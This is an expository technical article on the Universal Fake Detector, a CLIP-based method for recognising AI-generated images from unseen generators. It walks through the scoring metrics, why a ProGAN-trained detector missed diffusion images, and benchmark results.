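# The Universal Fake Detector: recognising images from generators it was not trained on

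## Generated images and how detectors of them are scored

The Universal Fake Detector (UnivFD) is a method for telling generated images from photographs. Ojha, Li and Lee introduced it in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023. It applies a very simple classifier to the output of a general-purpose image model that was not trained to detect fakes. A generated image is usually one whose every pixel comes from a trained model, called the generator. Detecting retouched photographs is a separate problem.

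People do poorly at the same task, and recent generators have made it harder. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis by Das for the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults identify images from early versions of Midjourney, a commercial generator, about 71% of the time. For images from models released since 2025, the figure is only 54%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues at Microsoft, reports that more than 12,500 players of an online quiz were right in 62% of some 287,000 judgements.

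How well people recognise generated images depends a good deal on the images and on who is looking. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 1,664 people real portraits mixed with portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, and the average score was 85.2%. Those generators were current in July 2025, so their age does not explain the high score. Among participants using phones, scores fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, and the ChatGPT-4o portraits were harder to judge than the Imagen 3 ones. Faces may be an easier subject because everyone has had practice with them. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that, in general, generated content has become harder to distinguish from real content since January 2025.

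Software can pick up differences that people miss. To build a detector for one generator, a programmer trains a classifier on that generator's images and real photographs. However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, point out that such a detector is likely to stop working as generation methods change. New generators appear every few months, so a detector in public use will soon receive images from models that did not exist when it was trained. Researchers call these unseen generators.

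### How generators make an image

Most generators fall into a few families according to how they work. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train together. The generator network turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator network receives either a generated image or a real photograph and estimates which it is. Training adjusts the discriminator to make its estimates more accurate, and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator more often rates its images as real. After training, the generator alone produces images, each in a single pass. ProGAN, StyleGAN and BigGAN are GANs, as are CycleGAN, which converts one picture into another (a horse into a zebra, say), and GauGAN, which fills in a map of labelled regions.

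A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real images in varying amounts, and the network learns to estimate the noise in each. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the estimated noise, usually with a text prompt steering every step. Users can change the number of steps. Ojha and colleagues give 200 steps as standard practice for the latent diffusion model (LDM) in their tests. Another diffusion model, Glide, takes 100 steps to make a 64-by-64-pixel image and 27 more to enlarge it to 256 by 256. An LDM saves computation by running its steps on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder network then expands into pixels.

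Autoregressive models build an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. A first network learns to encode any image as a grid of tokens, each an entry in a fixed list of small visual patterns. The main model then predicts the tokens one after another, each from the caption and the tokens before it. When the grid is full, a decoder turns it into pixels. OpenAI's first DALL-E, from 2021, worked this way.

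Near the end of the process, generators of all these types usually have to turn a small grid of numbers into a large image. This step, called upsampling, can leave regular traces. Suppose a layer doubles the length of a row of values by multiplying each value by some weights, adding the results to three neighbouring positions, and moving two positions along for the next value. Every second position then receives contributions from two values, and the positions in between receive only one. Unless the weights cancel the difference, the output alternates between slightly stronger and slightly weaker values. In two dimensions, this produces a faint checkerboard. People rarely notice it, but a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into repeating waves, shows it as bright spots in fixed places.

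The eleven generators that Wang and colleagues collected all build images by convolution and upsampling, so the researchers hoped to find a trace common to all of them. But the traces differ in detail. Ojha and colleagues trained a classifier on the Fourier transforms of CycleGAN images, a method that Zhang, Karaman and Chang proposed in 2019. The classifier reached 99.9% accuracy on CycleGAN and 99.7% on StarGAN, whose transforms show a very similar grid of spots. It did no better than guessing on three other GANs, ProGAN, StyleGAN and BigGAN.

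### Encoders, CLIP and linear probes

Images are hard to compare pixel by pixel, because shifting a picture sideways by a few pixels changes almost all of its pixel values. Detectors therefore work on features. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the image's feature vector. Training places the vectors of similar images close together, and the training task determines which similarities matter. An encoder is frozen if its weights stay unchanged when it is reused for a new task.

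CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images with their captions. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. For each batch of image-caption pairs, training compares every image's vector with every caption's vector, then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of all the others. This training doesn't use labels for real and generated images. UnivFD uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder, which cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and outputs a vector of 768 numbers.

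A linear probe is the smallest classifier one can usefully put on top of a frozen encoder. It multiplies each number in the feature vector by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score(x) = σ(w · φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the feature vector of image x, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With CLIP's 768 features, training sets only 769 numbers. The classifier of Wang and colleagues (the 2020 detector, after the year of its conference publication) is a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and training adjusted all of its more than 20 million weights. A linear probe cannot create new features, so if it separates two classes, the encoder's output already contained the information that separates them, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

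### Scores, thresholds and accuracy

A detector gives each image a score, which should be higher the more likely the image is to be generated. Images that score above a chosen threshold count as fake, and the rest count as real. When scores run from 0 to 1, the usual default threshold is 0.5. A score of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that an image is equally likely to be real or fake, especially if the image is unlike those in the training set.

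At a given threshold, recall is the share of generated images that the detector calls fake, and the false-positive rate is the share of real images that it calls fake. Some authors report the false-negative rate instead of recall, as Epoch AI does for detectors of AI-written text. This is the share of generated items that the detector misses, or one minus recall. Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false-positive rate but never reduce them, so improving one tends to worsen the other.

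Balanced accuracy puts the two into one number, the mean of the accuracy on generated images and the accuracy on real ones:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (recall + 1 − false-positive rate)

A detector that gives every image the same verdict has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Very different detectors can also have the same balanced accuracy. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares 19 general-purpose models with the participants in Kim and Kim's experiment. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, recognised all 132 generated portraits that it received, but only 77.3% of the real photographs. Its balanced accuracy was 88.6%, practically the same as the 88.5% scored by participants in their twenties.

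Balanced accuracy also gives real and generated images equal weight, although few places on the internet have equal numbers of each. For example, a detector with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% has a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. Among 10,000 images of which 100 are generated, it flags 80 of the generated ones and 495 of the real ones. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are generated, is therefore 14%.

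Other measures need no threshold and depend only on how the scores rank the images. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. The name refers to an equivalent definition, the area under the graph of recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. To compute average precision (AP), one ranks all the images from highest score to lowest, calculates the precision among the images down to and including each generated image, and takes the mean of these values. Random scores give an AUROC of 50% and an AP close to the share of generated images in the test set, which is 50% when half the images are generated. The mAP is the mean of the AP values over several test sets.

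Six images are enough to show how far ranking and accuracy can come apart:

| Image | Score | Verdict at threshold 0.5 | Verdict at threshold 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated A | 0.45 | real | fake |
| Generated B | 0.30 | real | fake |
| Generated C | 0.20 | real | fake |
| Photograph D | 0.10 | real | real |
| Photograph E | 0.05 | real | real |
| Photograph F | 0.02 | real | real |

Every generated image scores higher than every photograph, so AP and AUROC are both 100%. But at a threshold of 0.5, the detector classifies all six images as real. Its recall and false-positive rate are both zero, and its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. With the same scores and a threshold of 0.15, it classifies every image correctly.

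If photograph D instead scores 0.35, between A and B, seven of the nine possible pairs of a generated image and a photograph are still in the right order, and the AUROC falls to 78%. The precision at A, B and C is 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so AP is 81%. No threshold now classifies all six images correctly. The best thresholds, between 0.05 and 0.20, give a balanced accuracy of 83%.

Picking the best threshold requires knowing which test images are real and which are generated. Researchers call this an oracle threshold and use it to measure the highest accuracy the scores allow. Someone judging a picture of unknown origin doesn't have this information, so they must either keep the default threshold or calibrate, which means setting the threshold using sample images of known origin. If the samples come from a different generator than the picture, the threshold may be wrong.

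### Testing on unseen generators

The usual test trains a detector on images from one generator and then measures it on images from others. Wang and colleagues trained only on ProGAN, using 720,000 images, half of them real photographs and half generated by ProGAN in 20 object categories. They then tested on eleven generators, including ProGAN. They chose ProGAN because it can supply any number of good images and has a simple structure. They used only one generator because in practice nobody knows how many kinds of generator a detector will have to deal with, or which ones. Training on several would make the task easier.

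The test has equal numbers of generated and real images for each generator. The real images come from that generator's training data, and Wang and colleagues resized and cropped them following the generator's own procedure. Otherwise, a detector could score well by using differences in subject or processing, without being able to recognise generated images.

Ojha and colleagues kept ProGAN as the only training source and added diffusion models and an autoregressive model to the test. For the text-to-image models, they used captioned photographs from the web collection LAION as the real images and the captions as prompts, so that the real and generated images show similar things. They report AP together with accuracy averaged over real and generated images. For the older detectors, they set the threshold on ProGAN images held back from training, and for the 2020 detector they also computed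 the accuracy at an oracle threshold.

A detector's average score on such a test depends on how the designers divided the test into sets. Wang and colleagues' set for one generator, a model that brightens dark photographs, has 360 images and their set for another has 12,800, but both count equally in the mean. In the 2023 test, LDM and Glide each count three times because Ojha and colleagues ran them at three settings.

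## Why a detector trained on GAN images missed diffusion images

Before UnivFD, researchers usually built a detector by training a whole network on labelled real and generated images. The best-known example, the 2020 detector, recognised images from many generators it was not trained on. Ojha and colleagues found that this ability mostly did not extend to diffusion models, and their analysis of the failure led them to design UnivFD.

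### The 2020 detector

Wang and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and retrained it to tell ProGAN images from real ones. The real images came from LSUN, a photograph collection sorted by subject. The ProGAN images came from 20 separate models that ProGAN's developers had released, one for each category, such as cats or buses.

The variety of subjects mattered more than the number of images. Training on 72,000 images from two categories gave a mean AP of 81.3% over the eleven test generators. Training on the same number of images spread over all 20 categories gave 87.8%. The full set gave 90.8%, about the same as training on 16 categories.

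Wang and colleagues also augmented their training data, giving each image a 50% chance of being blurred and a 50% chance of JPEG compression at a random quality. Websites often alter pictures in similar ways, so one would expect this training to help with images from the web. On undamaged test images, AP rose from 72.2% to 88.2% for BigGAN and from 67.0% to 98.1% for GauGAN, but fell from 93.6% to 63.9% for SAN, a network that enlarges photographs. Wang and colleagues point out that only fine detail can distinguish SAN's output from a photograph, and blurring removes fine detail. They also released a version trained with 10% probabilities.

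The resulting detector transferred well to other GANs, with an AP of 98.5% on StyleGAN and 96.8% on CycleGAN. It did even better on CRN and IMLE, two generators trained without a discriminator (98.9% and 99.5%). These models share convolution and upsampling with ProGAN, so the common trace probably comes from there. StyleGAN2 appeared after Wang and colleagues first wrote their paper, and the 10% version reached 99.1% on it. They concluded that a detector can work on future generators that use similar building blocks.

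Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, rebuilt the detector from scratch and confirmed the main trends. Their mean AP was 93.8%, or 91.4% after they corrected a difference in how they applied the blur and compression. Results on three of the test sets, including SAN, varied by several points between runs with identical settings, so small differences on those sets mean little.

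### Nearly all diffusion images passed as real

Ojha and colleagues tested the 50% version on newer generators. The table gives its accuracy on real and generated images separately. Guided, which other papers call ADM, is a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. DALL-E here is DALL-E mini, an open-source version of the original.

| Test set | Real images called real | Generated images called fake | Average |
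|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.64% | 62.91% | 80.77% |
| GauGAN | 99.40% | 59.10% | 79.25% |
| LDM, 200 steps | 99.61% | 3.05% | 51.33% |
| Guided | 99.14% | 4.67% | 51.90% |
| DALL-E mini | 99.61% | 4.90% | 52.26% |

The 2020 detector's average accuracy of 51% comes from calling nearly every image real. Given 1,000 photographs and 1,000 LDM images, it would call about 4 of the photographs and 30 of the LDM images fake. A detector that guessed would have about the same average, but it would call about half of the photographs fake.

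The detector showed a milder form of the same bias on GANs. Its AP for CycleGAN was above 96%, yet it missed more than a third of CycleGAN's images at the threshold that suited ProGAN. The threshold therefore explains part of the problem, but even an oracle threshold brought average accuracy on LDM to only 63%.

Two other groups got similar results with the 2020 detector. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, measured an accuracy of 51.0% on LDM and 50.9% on Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model based on LDM. The AUROC was 62.5% and 65.9%. Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, compared five GANs and five diffusion models, all trained on LSUN's bedroom photographs so that the images would have the same subject. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector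 caught an average of 74.3% of the GAN images and 9.0% of the diffusion images.

Ricker and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 78.6% for the five diffusion models, so the scores still partly separated generated images from photographs. On images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from users' prompts, however, the AUROC was 43.7%, meaning that photographs tended to get slightly higher scores than the generated images.

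### The sink class

Ojha and colleagues attribute the lopsided errors to the training task. To separate ProGAN images from photographs, a network only has to learn the trace that ProGAN leaves. It can classify everything else as real and still make almost no mistakes in training, so it need not learn anything that photographs have in common. Ojha and colleagues call the resulting "real" class a sink class because it receives every image that lacks the learned trace, including LDM images.

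The accuracy figures show directly that the detector mistakes fake images for real ones and rarely the reverse. It is harder to establish what the network learned. Ojha and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis and support it mostly with plots.

The paper's main plot uses t-SNE, a method that draws feature vectors as points on a flat map, with similar vectors near each other. The features come from the detector's second-to-last layer for four sets of images: ProGAN images, the photographs ProGAN was trained on, LDM images, and photographs from LAION. The map has two clusters. One contains the ProGAN images, and the other contains the LDM images mixed in with both sets of photographs.

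The ProGAN cluster is also much tighter, and Ojha and colleagues infer that the network found a common property more easily in ProGAN images than in photographs. This is weak evidence because t-SNE adjusts its scale to how crowded each part of the data is. Ricker and colleagues made a better measurement by calculating the distance between image sets in the full 2,048-dimensional feature space. Using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, they found that diffusion images were considerably closer to the photographs than GAN images were.

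*Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that the fake class is easier to learn. Yan, Wang and colleagues trained Xception, an image network, on manipulated faces. Within a few iterations, the loss (the error that training reduces) was very low on fakes and about 100 times larger on real images. The paper suggests that this happens because the training set has only a few kinds of fake but a great variety of real images. Detecting manipulated faces is a different problem from detecting wholly generated images, but the ProGAN training set has the same imbalance.

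#### Frequency patterns

The sink-class account does not by itself explain why ProGAN's trace appears in images from other GANs but not in those from diffusion models. To investigate this, Ojha and colleagues compared frequency spectra. They subtracted a blurred copy from each image to leave the fine detail, averaged the results for 2,000 images from each source, and took the Fourier transform. StarGAN and CycleGAN produced regular patterns of bright spots. The diffusion models Guided and LDM did not, and their spectra resembled the one for LAION photographs. *GenImage* (2023), which introduced a million-scale image benchmark, reports a similar contrast between the grid in BigGAN's spectrum and the nearly clean spectra of diffusion models.

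Other measurements gave a different result for LDM. Corvi and colleagues isolated the fine detail with a different filter and found strong peaks for LDM, Stable Diffusion and Glide, with much weaker ones for ADM and DALL-E 2. Ricker and colleagues averaged 10,000 images per generator and saw a clear grid for LDM, though fainter than for GANs, and almost nothing for the other four diffusion models. They suspect that LDM's decoder produces the grid, because its developers trained it against a discriminator, as in a GAN. If they are right, LDM images carry a periodic trace, and the 2020 detector still missed them.

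ProGAN is another difficulty, because it is the one generator whose trace the network certainly learned, yet Ojha and colleagues' plot of spectra omits it. In Wang and colleagues' spectra, ProGAN and BigGAN show relatively few periodic patterns. Their detector also kept a perfect AP on ProGAN images after blurring and compression, which they take as a sign that the trace extends over many frequencies. The sink class requires only that ProGAN's trace, whatever it consists of, is rare in diffusion images, so it doesn't depend on a grid. But the narrower claim that the network learned the patterns visible in the spectra is poorly supported. Ojha and colleagues did not test it directly by copying ProGAN's trace onto photographs and checking whether the detector then classifies them as fake.

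The grid explanation works much better for the frequency-based detector that Ojha and colleagues trained on CycleGAN images, using the method from Zhang, Karaman and Chang's *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019). It caught every generated image from CycleGAN and StarGAN, whose spectra share a three-by-three grid of spots in the middle. On other generators its errors were as one-sided as those of the 2020 detector. It classified 99.6% of the real images correctly, but caught only 1.8% of BigGAN's images, 0.9% of GauGAN's, 1.3% of LDM's and none of StyleGAN's. Most of the missed generators also leave frequency patterns, but these differ from CycleGAN's. The detector succeeded almost only where the grid was present, so it missed images from other GANs as well as from LDM, a diffusion model.

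#### Features of real images

*Stay-Positive* (Rajan and Lee, 2025), a later paper from the same university group, complicates the idea that such networks learn nothing about photographs. It studies a ResNet-50 that Corvi and colleagues had trained on LDM images. In the version it analyses, no feature entering the last layer can be negative, so features with a positive weight push the score towards "fake" and those with a negative weight push it towards "real". Adding up the two groups separately shows how much each contributes to a verdict.

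Rajan and Lee passed 3,000 photographs through the encoder and decoder of LDM, and did the same with FLUX, a newer and better model. The FLUX copies showed the same scenes as the LDM copies, but had much lower "fake" sums and often stronger "real" sums. Rajan and Lee suggest that the network had associated fine detail with photographs because LDM renders it badly, but FLUX renders it well. The network had therefore learned some features of real images, and these led to errors.

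Some of these features have nothing to do with cameras. LSUN's creators had compressed its photographs in the WEBP format, and Rajan and Lee found that a detector trained with those photographs as its real class was worse at spotting generated images once they were compressed in WEBP too. The 2020 detector also learned from LSUN photographs, so it may have picked up the same cue, although the experiment did not include it.

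To fix this, they deliberately make the "real" class a sink by retraining the last layer and setting any negative weight to zero, so that only signs of generation can affect the score. This made the detectors more robust to compression and better at recognising newer models such as FLUX. A sink class is reasonable for their goal of recognising generators from one known family, because an image without that family's traces did not come from it. The sink becomes a fault when the detector has to judge images from families it has no data on.

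### Fine-tuning CLIP and adding a second generator

Replacing the ResNet-50 with a stronger network did not help when Ojha and colleagues tried it. They took the CLIP image encoder that UnivFD uses and trained all of its weights on the ProGAN data, with the same blurring and compression. Its average accuracy over the 19 test sets in their benchmark was 60.57%, compared with 64.73% for the ResNet-50. Its errors were just as lopsided, with 98.37% of real images classified correctly but only 22.99% of generated ones, and 3.91% of those from LDM. Ojha and colleagues think that a larger network overfits to ProGAN's trace more easily.

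The 60.57% figure depends heavily on the training setup. Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole CLIP encoder on ProGAN images and reported 86.22% on the same benchmark, about five points above their own rerun of UnivFD. The two papers give different batch sizes (256 and 48) and learning rates, and neither shows which difference matters. The 60.57% result therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning CLIP must fail.

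Fine-tuning seems to narrow what the encoder represents. Yan and colleagues counted the independent directions that account for most of the variation in its feature vectors, and the number fell from 479 to 238 after fine-tuning. They also found that methods that preserved more of these directions were more accurate. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning CLIP, images from different generators form clearly separate clusters, which suggests that the features represent particular generators more than generated images in general.

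The other obvious fix is to train on more varied data. Ojha and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier as the 2020 detector on images from both ProGAN and LDM, with photographs from LSUN and LAION as the real class. It did well on ProGAN and all three settings of LDM, but remained poor on generators outside the training set, including Glide, which is also a diffusion model. This suggests that adding a generator to the training set helps a detector only with that generator and its close relatives.

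Ricker and colleagues got a more hopeful result by retraining the 2020 detector's architecture on their bedroom images. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a version trained on all five GANs caught 26.34% of diffusion images, while a version trained on all five diffusion models caught 94.26% of GAN images. They conclude that detectors fail to transfer from GANs to diffusion models but not the other way, because diffusion images have fewer traces peculiar to their own family and so lead the network to learn more of the traces that both families share.

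However, Ojha and colleagues also trained a classifier on LDM images alone, and its mean AP on GANs was only 60.17%. The choice of LDM may explain the difference, since it was the only diffusion model in Ricker and colleagues' set with a strong grid of its own. Ricker and colleagues also used only bedroom images, while Ojha and colleagues trained on varied web images and tested on other collections.

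Corvi and colleagues' results also suggest that LDM is a special case. They trained a modified ResNet-50 on LDM images and tested it on resized and compressed pictures. Its accuracy was 97.1% on LDM and 99.7% on Stable Diffusion, but 52.9% on ADM, another diffusion model. It did better on Taming Transformers (78.2%) and DALL-E mini (73.9%), which are not diffusion models but, like LDM, finish with a decoder network. The accuracy of a detector trained on LDM may therefore depend more on whether the generator has a similar decoder than on whether it uses diffusion.

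## The Universal Fake Detector and its 2023 test

A network trained on ProGAN images tends to learn ProGAN's trace and little else, so Ojha and colleagues took their features from a network that had not been trained to separate real images from generated ones. The encoder in UnivFD stays fixed, and the ProGAN data are used only to decide which of its feature vectors count as fake. They tried doing this by comparing an image with stored examples and by training a linear probe.

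### Choosing the encoder

Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparing images, so Ojha and colleagues needed an encoder. They wanted one trained on a huge variety of images, since a general detector has to handle faces, landscapes and everything else. They also wanted it to keep fine detail, where generated images mostly differ from photographs. They chose CLIP for its 400 million training images, and the ViT-L/14 version because its 14-pixel patches are smaller than those of other versions. The benefit of smaller patches is a plausible guess, since none of their experiments changes the patch size alone.

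At test time, the code that the Wisconsin AI and Vision Lab released with the paper cuts a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the centre of the image, without resizing it first. The encoder divides this square into 256 patches, turns each into a vector, and adds one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch. The vectors then pass through 24 layers, and in each layer every vector can take in information from all the others. After the last layer, the encoder keeps only the class token and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to produce the 768 numbers that were compared with captions when CLIP was trained.

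The centre crop matters little for the 256-pixel images that make up most of the 2023 test, because it covers about 77% of each image. The same crop covers less than 5% of a 1,024-pixel square image.

### Nearest neighbour

The first version of UnivFD has no training step. The program runs every training image through the encoder and stores the results in two banks, one for the photographs r₁, r₂, … and one for the generated images f₁, f₂, …. It then measures how far a new image's vector is from the stored ones, using cosine distance:

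d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

This distance depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The verdict goes to the bank that contains the closest vector:

pred(x) = 1 (fake) if minᵢ d(φ(x), φ(fᵢ)) < minᵢ d(φ(x), φ(rᵢ)), and 0 (real) otherwise

An example with two numbers per image instead of 768 shows the arithmetic. Suppose the new image has the vector x = (2, 0), and each bank holds two images:

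| Stored image | Vector | Cosine similarity to x | Distance to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph R1 | (24, 7) | 48/50 = 0.960 | 0.040 |
| Photograph R2 | (5, 12) | 10/26 = 0.385 | 0.615 |
| Generated F1 | (12, 5) | 24/26 = 0.923 | 0.077 |
| Generated F2 | (4, 3) | 8/10 = 0.800 | 0.200 |

The closest photograph is at distance 0.040 and the closest generated image at 0.077, so the program classifies the image as real. The margin is small, and the result depends on a single stored photograph. To reduce this dependence, the program can take a majority vote among the k closest vectors. With k = 3, these are R1, F1 and F2, so the program classifies the image as fake by two votes to one. Ojha and colleagues tried k = 1, 3, 5 and 9. The same distances can also give a score for ranking images, for instance the distance to the closest photograph minus the distance to the closest generated image.

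This rule has no default verdict. The 2020 detector could call an image real just because it lacked ProGAN's trace, whereas this rule does so only if the image lies closer to some photograph than to any ProGAN image. That removes the mechanism behind the sink class, but an image from an unseen generator may still lie closer to the photographs and be wrongly called real.

### The linear probe

The second version replaces the banks with a linear probe, the weighted sum and sigmoid that give score(x) = σ(w · φ(x) + b). Training chooses the 768 weights and the constant b to minimise the binary cross-entropy loss:

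L = − Σᵢ log score(fᵢ) − Σᵢ log(1 − score(rᵢ))

The first sum runs over generated images and the second over photographs. A generated image with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most. During training, the released code blurs half of the images and JPEG-compresses half, as Wang and colleagues did. It also measures accuracy on ProGAN images held back from training, and stops when lowering the learning rate further no longer helps.

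The probe learns from labels, so it departs less from the older method than nearest neighbour does. Ojha and colleagues expected the probe and nearest neighbour to behave alike because the probe has so few adjustable numbers. One difference is that the length of the feature vector affects the probe's weighted sum but not cosine distance, so doubling every number in a vector doubles the sum and leaves the nearest neighbours unchanged.

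The probe also takes far less memory and computation than the nearest-neighbour method. It stores 769 numbers, while the nearest-neighbour banks hold 720,000 vectors, or about 553 million numbers, with the full training set. The nearest-neighbour method also has to compare each new image with every vector unless the program uses a faster search.

### The 19 test sets

The test follows the protocol of the 2020 detector, with ProGAN as the only source of generated training images. Eleven of the 19 test sets come from Wang and colleagues. Six contain GAN images, and the other five are a mixed group:

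- CRN and IMLE turn maps of labelled regions into street scenes. Their "real" images are frames from the video game *Grand Theft Auto*, so a detector has to accept computer graphics as real.
- SITD brightens photographs taken in the dark, and SAN enlarges small ones. Both start from a genuine picture.
- DeepFake contains video frames in which a program has replaced one person's face with another's and blended the edges. Wang and colleagues included it as a case outside their main goal, which was to detect images that come straight from a generator.

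Ojha and colleagues added eight sets. One pairs images from Guided with real photographs from ImageNet. The other seven use real photographs from LAION, with three sets of generated images from LDM, three from Glide and one from DALL-E mini. One of the LDM sets uses classifier-free guidance, a common technique for making an image follow its prompt more closely. At each step, the model estimates the noise with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference.

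The published results for the diffusion sets and DALL-E mini use 10,000 randomly chosen images. To save space, the Wisconsin AI and Vision Lab released only 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images per set. Later papers call these released sets, together with the eleven older ones, the UniversalFakeDetect benchmark.

UnivFD's competitors included the 2020 detector (in the versions trained with 10% and 50% blur and compression), the fully fine-tuned CLIP encoder, and the frequency-based detector trained on CycleGAN. Two others focus on local detail. The patch classifier that Chai, Bau, Lim and Isola published in 2020 uses only a network's early layers, so each decision depends on a small part of the image. The co-occurrence method of Nataraj and colleagues (2019) counts how often each pair of pixel values appears side by side and trains a network on the table of counts.

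### Results

On the eight sets from diffusion and autoregressive models, Ojha and colleagues measured a mAP of 90.58% for nearest neighbour with k = 1 and 95.00% for the linear probe. The better version of the 2020 detector, with 10% augmentation, reached 75.51%. The table compares these results with those of the two methods based on local detail, using averages calculated from the figures for each test set.

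| Detector | mAP, six GANs | mAP, eight diffusion and autoregressive sets | mAP, all 19 sets | Accuracy, all 19 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 detector, 10% augmentation | 94.2% | 75.5% | 83.6% | 69.6% |
| 2020 detector, 50% augmentation | 96.1% | 70.0% | 81.5% | 64.7% |
| Patch classifier (Xception) | 74.4% | 82.3% | 77.7% | 71.2% |
| Co-occurrence | 75.2% | 85.5% | 78.1% | 66.9% |
| UnivFD, nearest neighbour, k = 1 | 96.4% | 90.6% | 90.3% | 82.3% |
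| UnivFD, linear probe | 99.3% | 95.0% | 93.4% | 81.4% |

Only the two UnivFD rows have high figures for both groups of generators. The paper's headline gains, 15 points of mAP for nearest neighbour and 19 for the probe, are somewhat generous because they compare UnivFD with the older method that did best over all 19 sets, which was not the best on diffusion images. Against the co-occurrence detector, the gains on the eight newer sets are about 5 and 9 points. That detector is close to guessing on BigGAN and GauGAN, but its result on the newer sets shows that a method trained only on ProGAN could already detect some signs of diffusion.

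The results are similar for accuracy. On the eight newer sets, the probe averages 82.0% and nearest neighbour averages between 82.0% and 84.6%, depending on k. The better 2020 detector averages 58.6% and the patch classifier 72.5%.

The linear probe ranks images better than nearest neighbour but is less accurate overall than every nearest-neighbour variant. On CRN, its average precision is 96.72% but its accuracy is only 59.50% because of where the threshold lies.

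The 2020 detector with 50% augmentation outperformed UnivFD on some test sets. It was far more accurate on CRN (87.58%) and IMLE (94.07%), and its AP on SITD was 86.0%, compared with 61.32% for UnivFD's linear probe and 78.46% for its nearest-neighbour version. CRN and IMLE images probably share ProGAN's trace, which favours a detector that specialises in that trace over one that uses a general-purpose feature space.

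#### Later detectors on the same benchmark

Later researchers have used UnivFD's 81.38% as a baseline, and the leading methods now score well above it on UnivFD's own benchmark. *Towards Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection via Image-Adaptive Prompt Learning* (2025) lists it beside two newer detectors, AIDE at 86.57% and C2P-CLIP at 93.79%. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports a best average of 97.3%, also with training only on ProGAN.

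The 2025 paper reports the linear probe's accuracy for UnivFD, but its AP figures for UnivFD, which average 90.14%, match nearest neighbour with k = 9. The probe's mAP was 93.38%, so C2P-CLIP's lead in mAP over the better version of UnivFD is 5.3 points, not the 8.5 points calculated from the paper's figures. The averages also don't show that Guided remains a weak spot. C2P-CLIP scores 69.10% on it, slightly less than the probe's 70.03%, although on LDM images made with guidance it gets 97.25%, compared with the probe's 73.76%.

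### The images it missed

Ojha and colleagues report nearest-neighbour accuracy separately for real and generated images. The next table shows both figures for k = 9, the variant with the highest average accuracy (84.25%). It also gives the share of generated images that the 50% version of the 2020 detector caught.

| Test set | Real images called real | Generated images called fake | Generated images caught by the 2020 detector |
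|---|---|---|---|
| LDM, 200 steps | 92.39% | 90.20% | 3.05% |
| LDM, 200 steps with guidance | 92.39% | 51.65% | 4.26% |
| Glide, 100 and 27 steps | 92.39% | 85.70% | 9.25% |
| DALL-E mini | 92.39% | 70.55% | 4.90% |
| Guided | 93.34% | 48.77% | 4.67% |
| DeepFake | 96.00% | 73.00% | 2.52% |
| CRN | 96.47% | 42.06% | 75.95% |
| SAN | 95.00% | 27.00% | 0.00% |
| SITD | 61.00% | 82.00% | 13.89% |
| Mean of all 19 sets | 92.56% | 75.95% | 30.20% |

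This version of UnivFD detects far more plain LDM images than the 2020 detector, but it also raises more false alarms. Given 1,000 photographs and 1,000 LDM images, it would flag about 902 of the LDM images and 76 of the photographs as fake, while the 2020 detector would flag 30 and 4. UnivFD's 7.6% false-positive rate on ordinary web photographs would be a serious problem for anyone screening a large collection in which few images are generated.

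The LAION figure is the same in four rows because those sets use the same photographs. In effect, the benchmark measures the false-positive rate on web photographs once and counts it seven times.

Most of the remaining errors are fake images that UnivFD labels as real. It still misses about half of Guided's images. With the same model and number of steps, it caught 90.20% of LDM's images without guidance and 51.65% with it. Cutting the steps from 200 to 100 made no difference to the share it caught. People who make images for others to see are likely to use guidance, because it helps the image match the prompt, so the 51.65% figure is probably closer to what UnivFD would catch in practice.

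UnivFD's recall was 27% on SAN, whose enlarged photographs differ from real ones only in fine detail. This figure is rough because SAN has only 440 images, and the released evaluation script falls back to 100 real and 100 generated images for sets this small. If the 2023 run did the same, UnivFD caught 27 of 100 generated images, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 19% to 37%. On SITD, which is equally small, UnivFD made the opposite mistake and called 39% of the real photographs fake.

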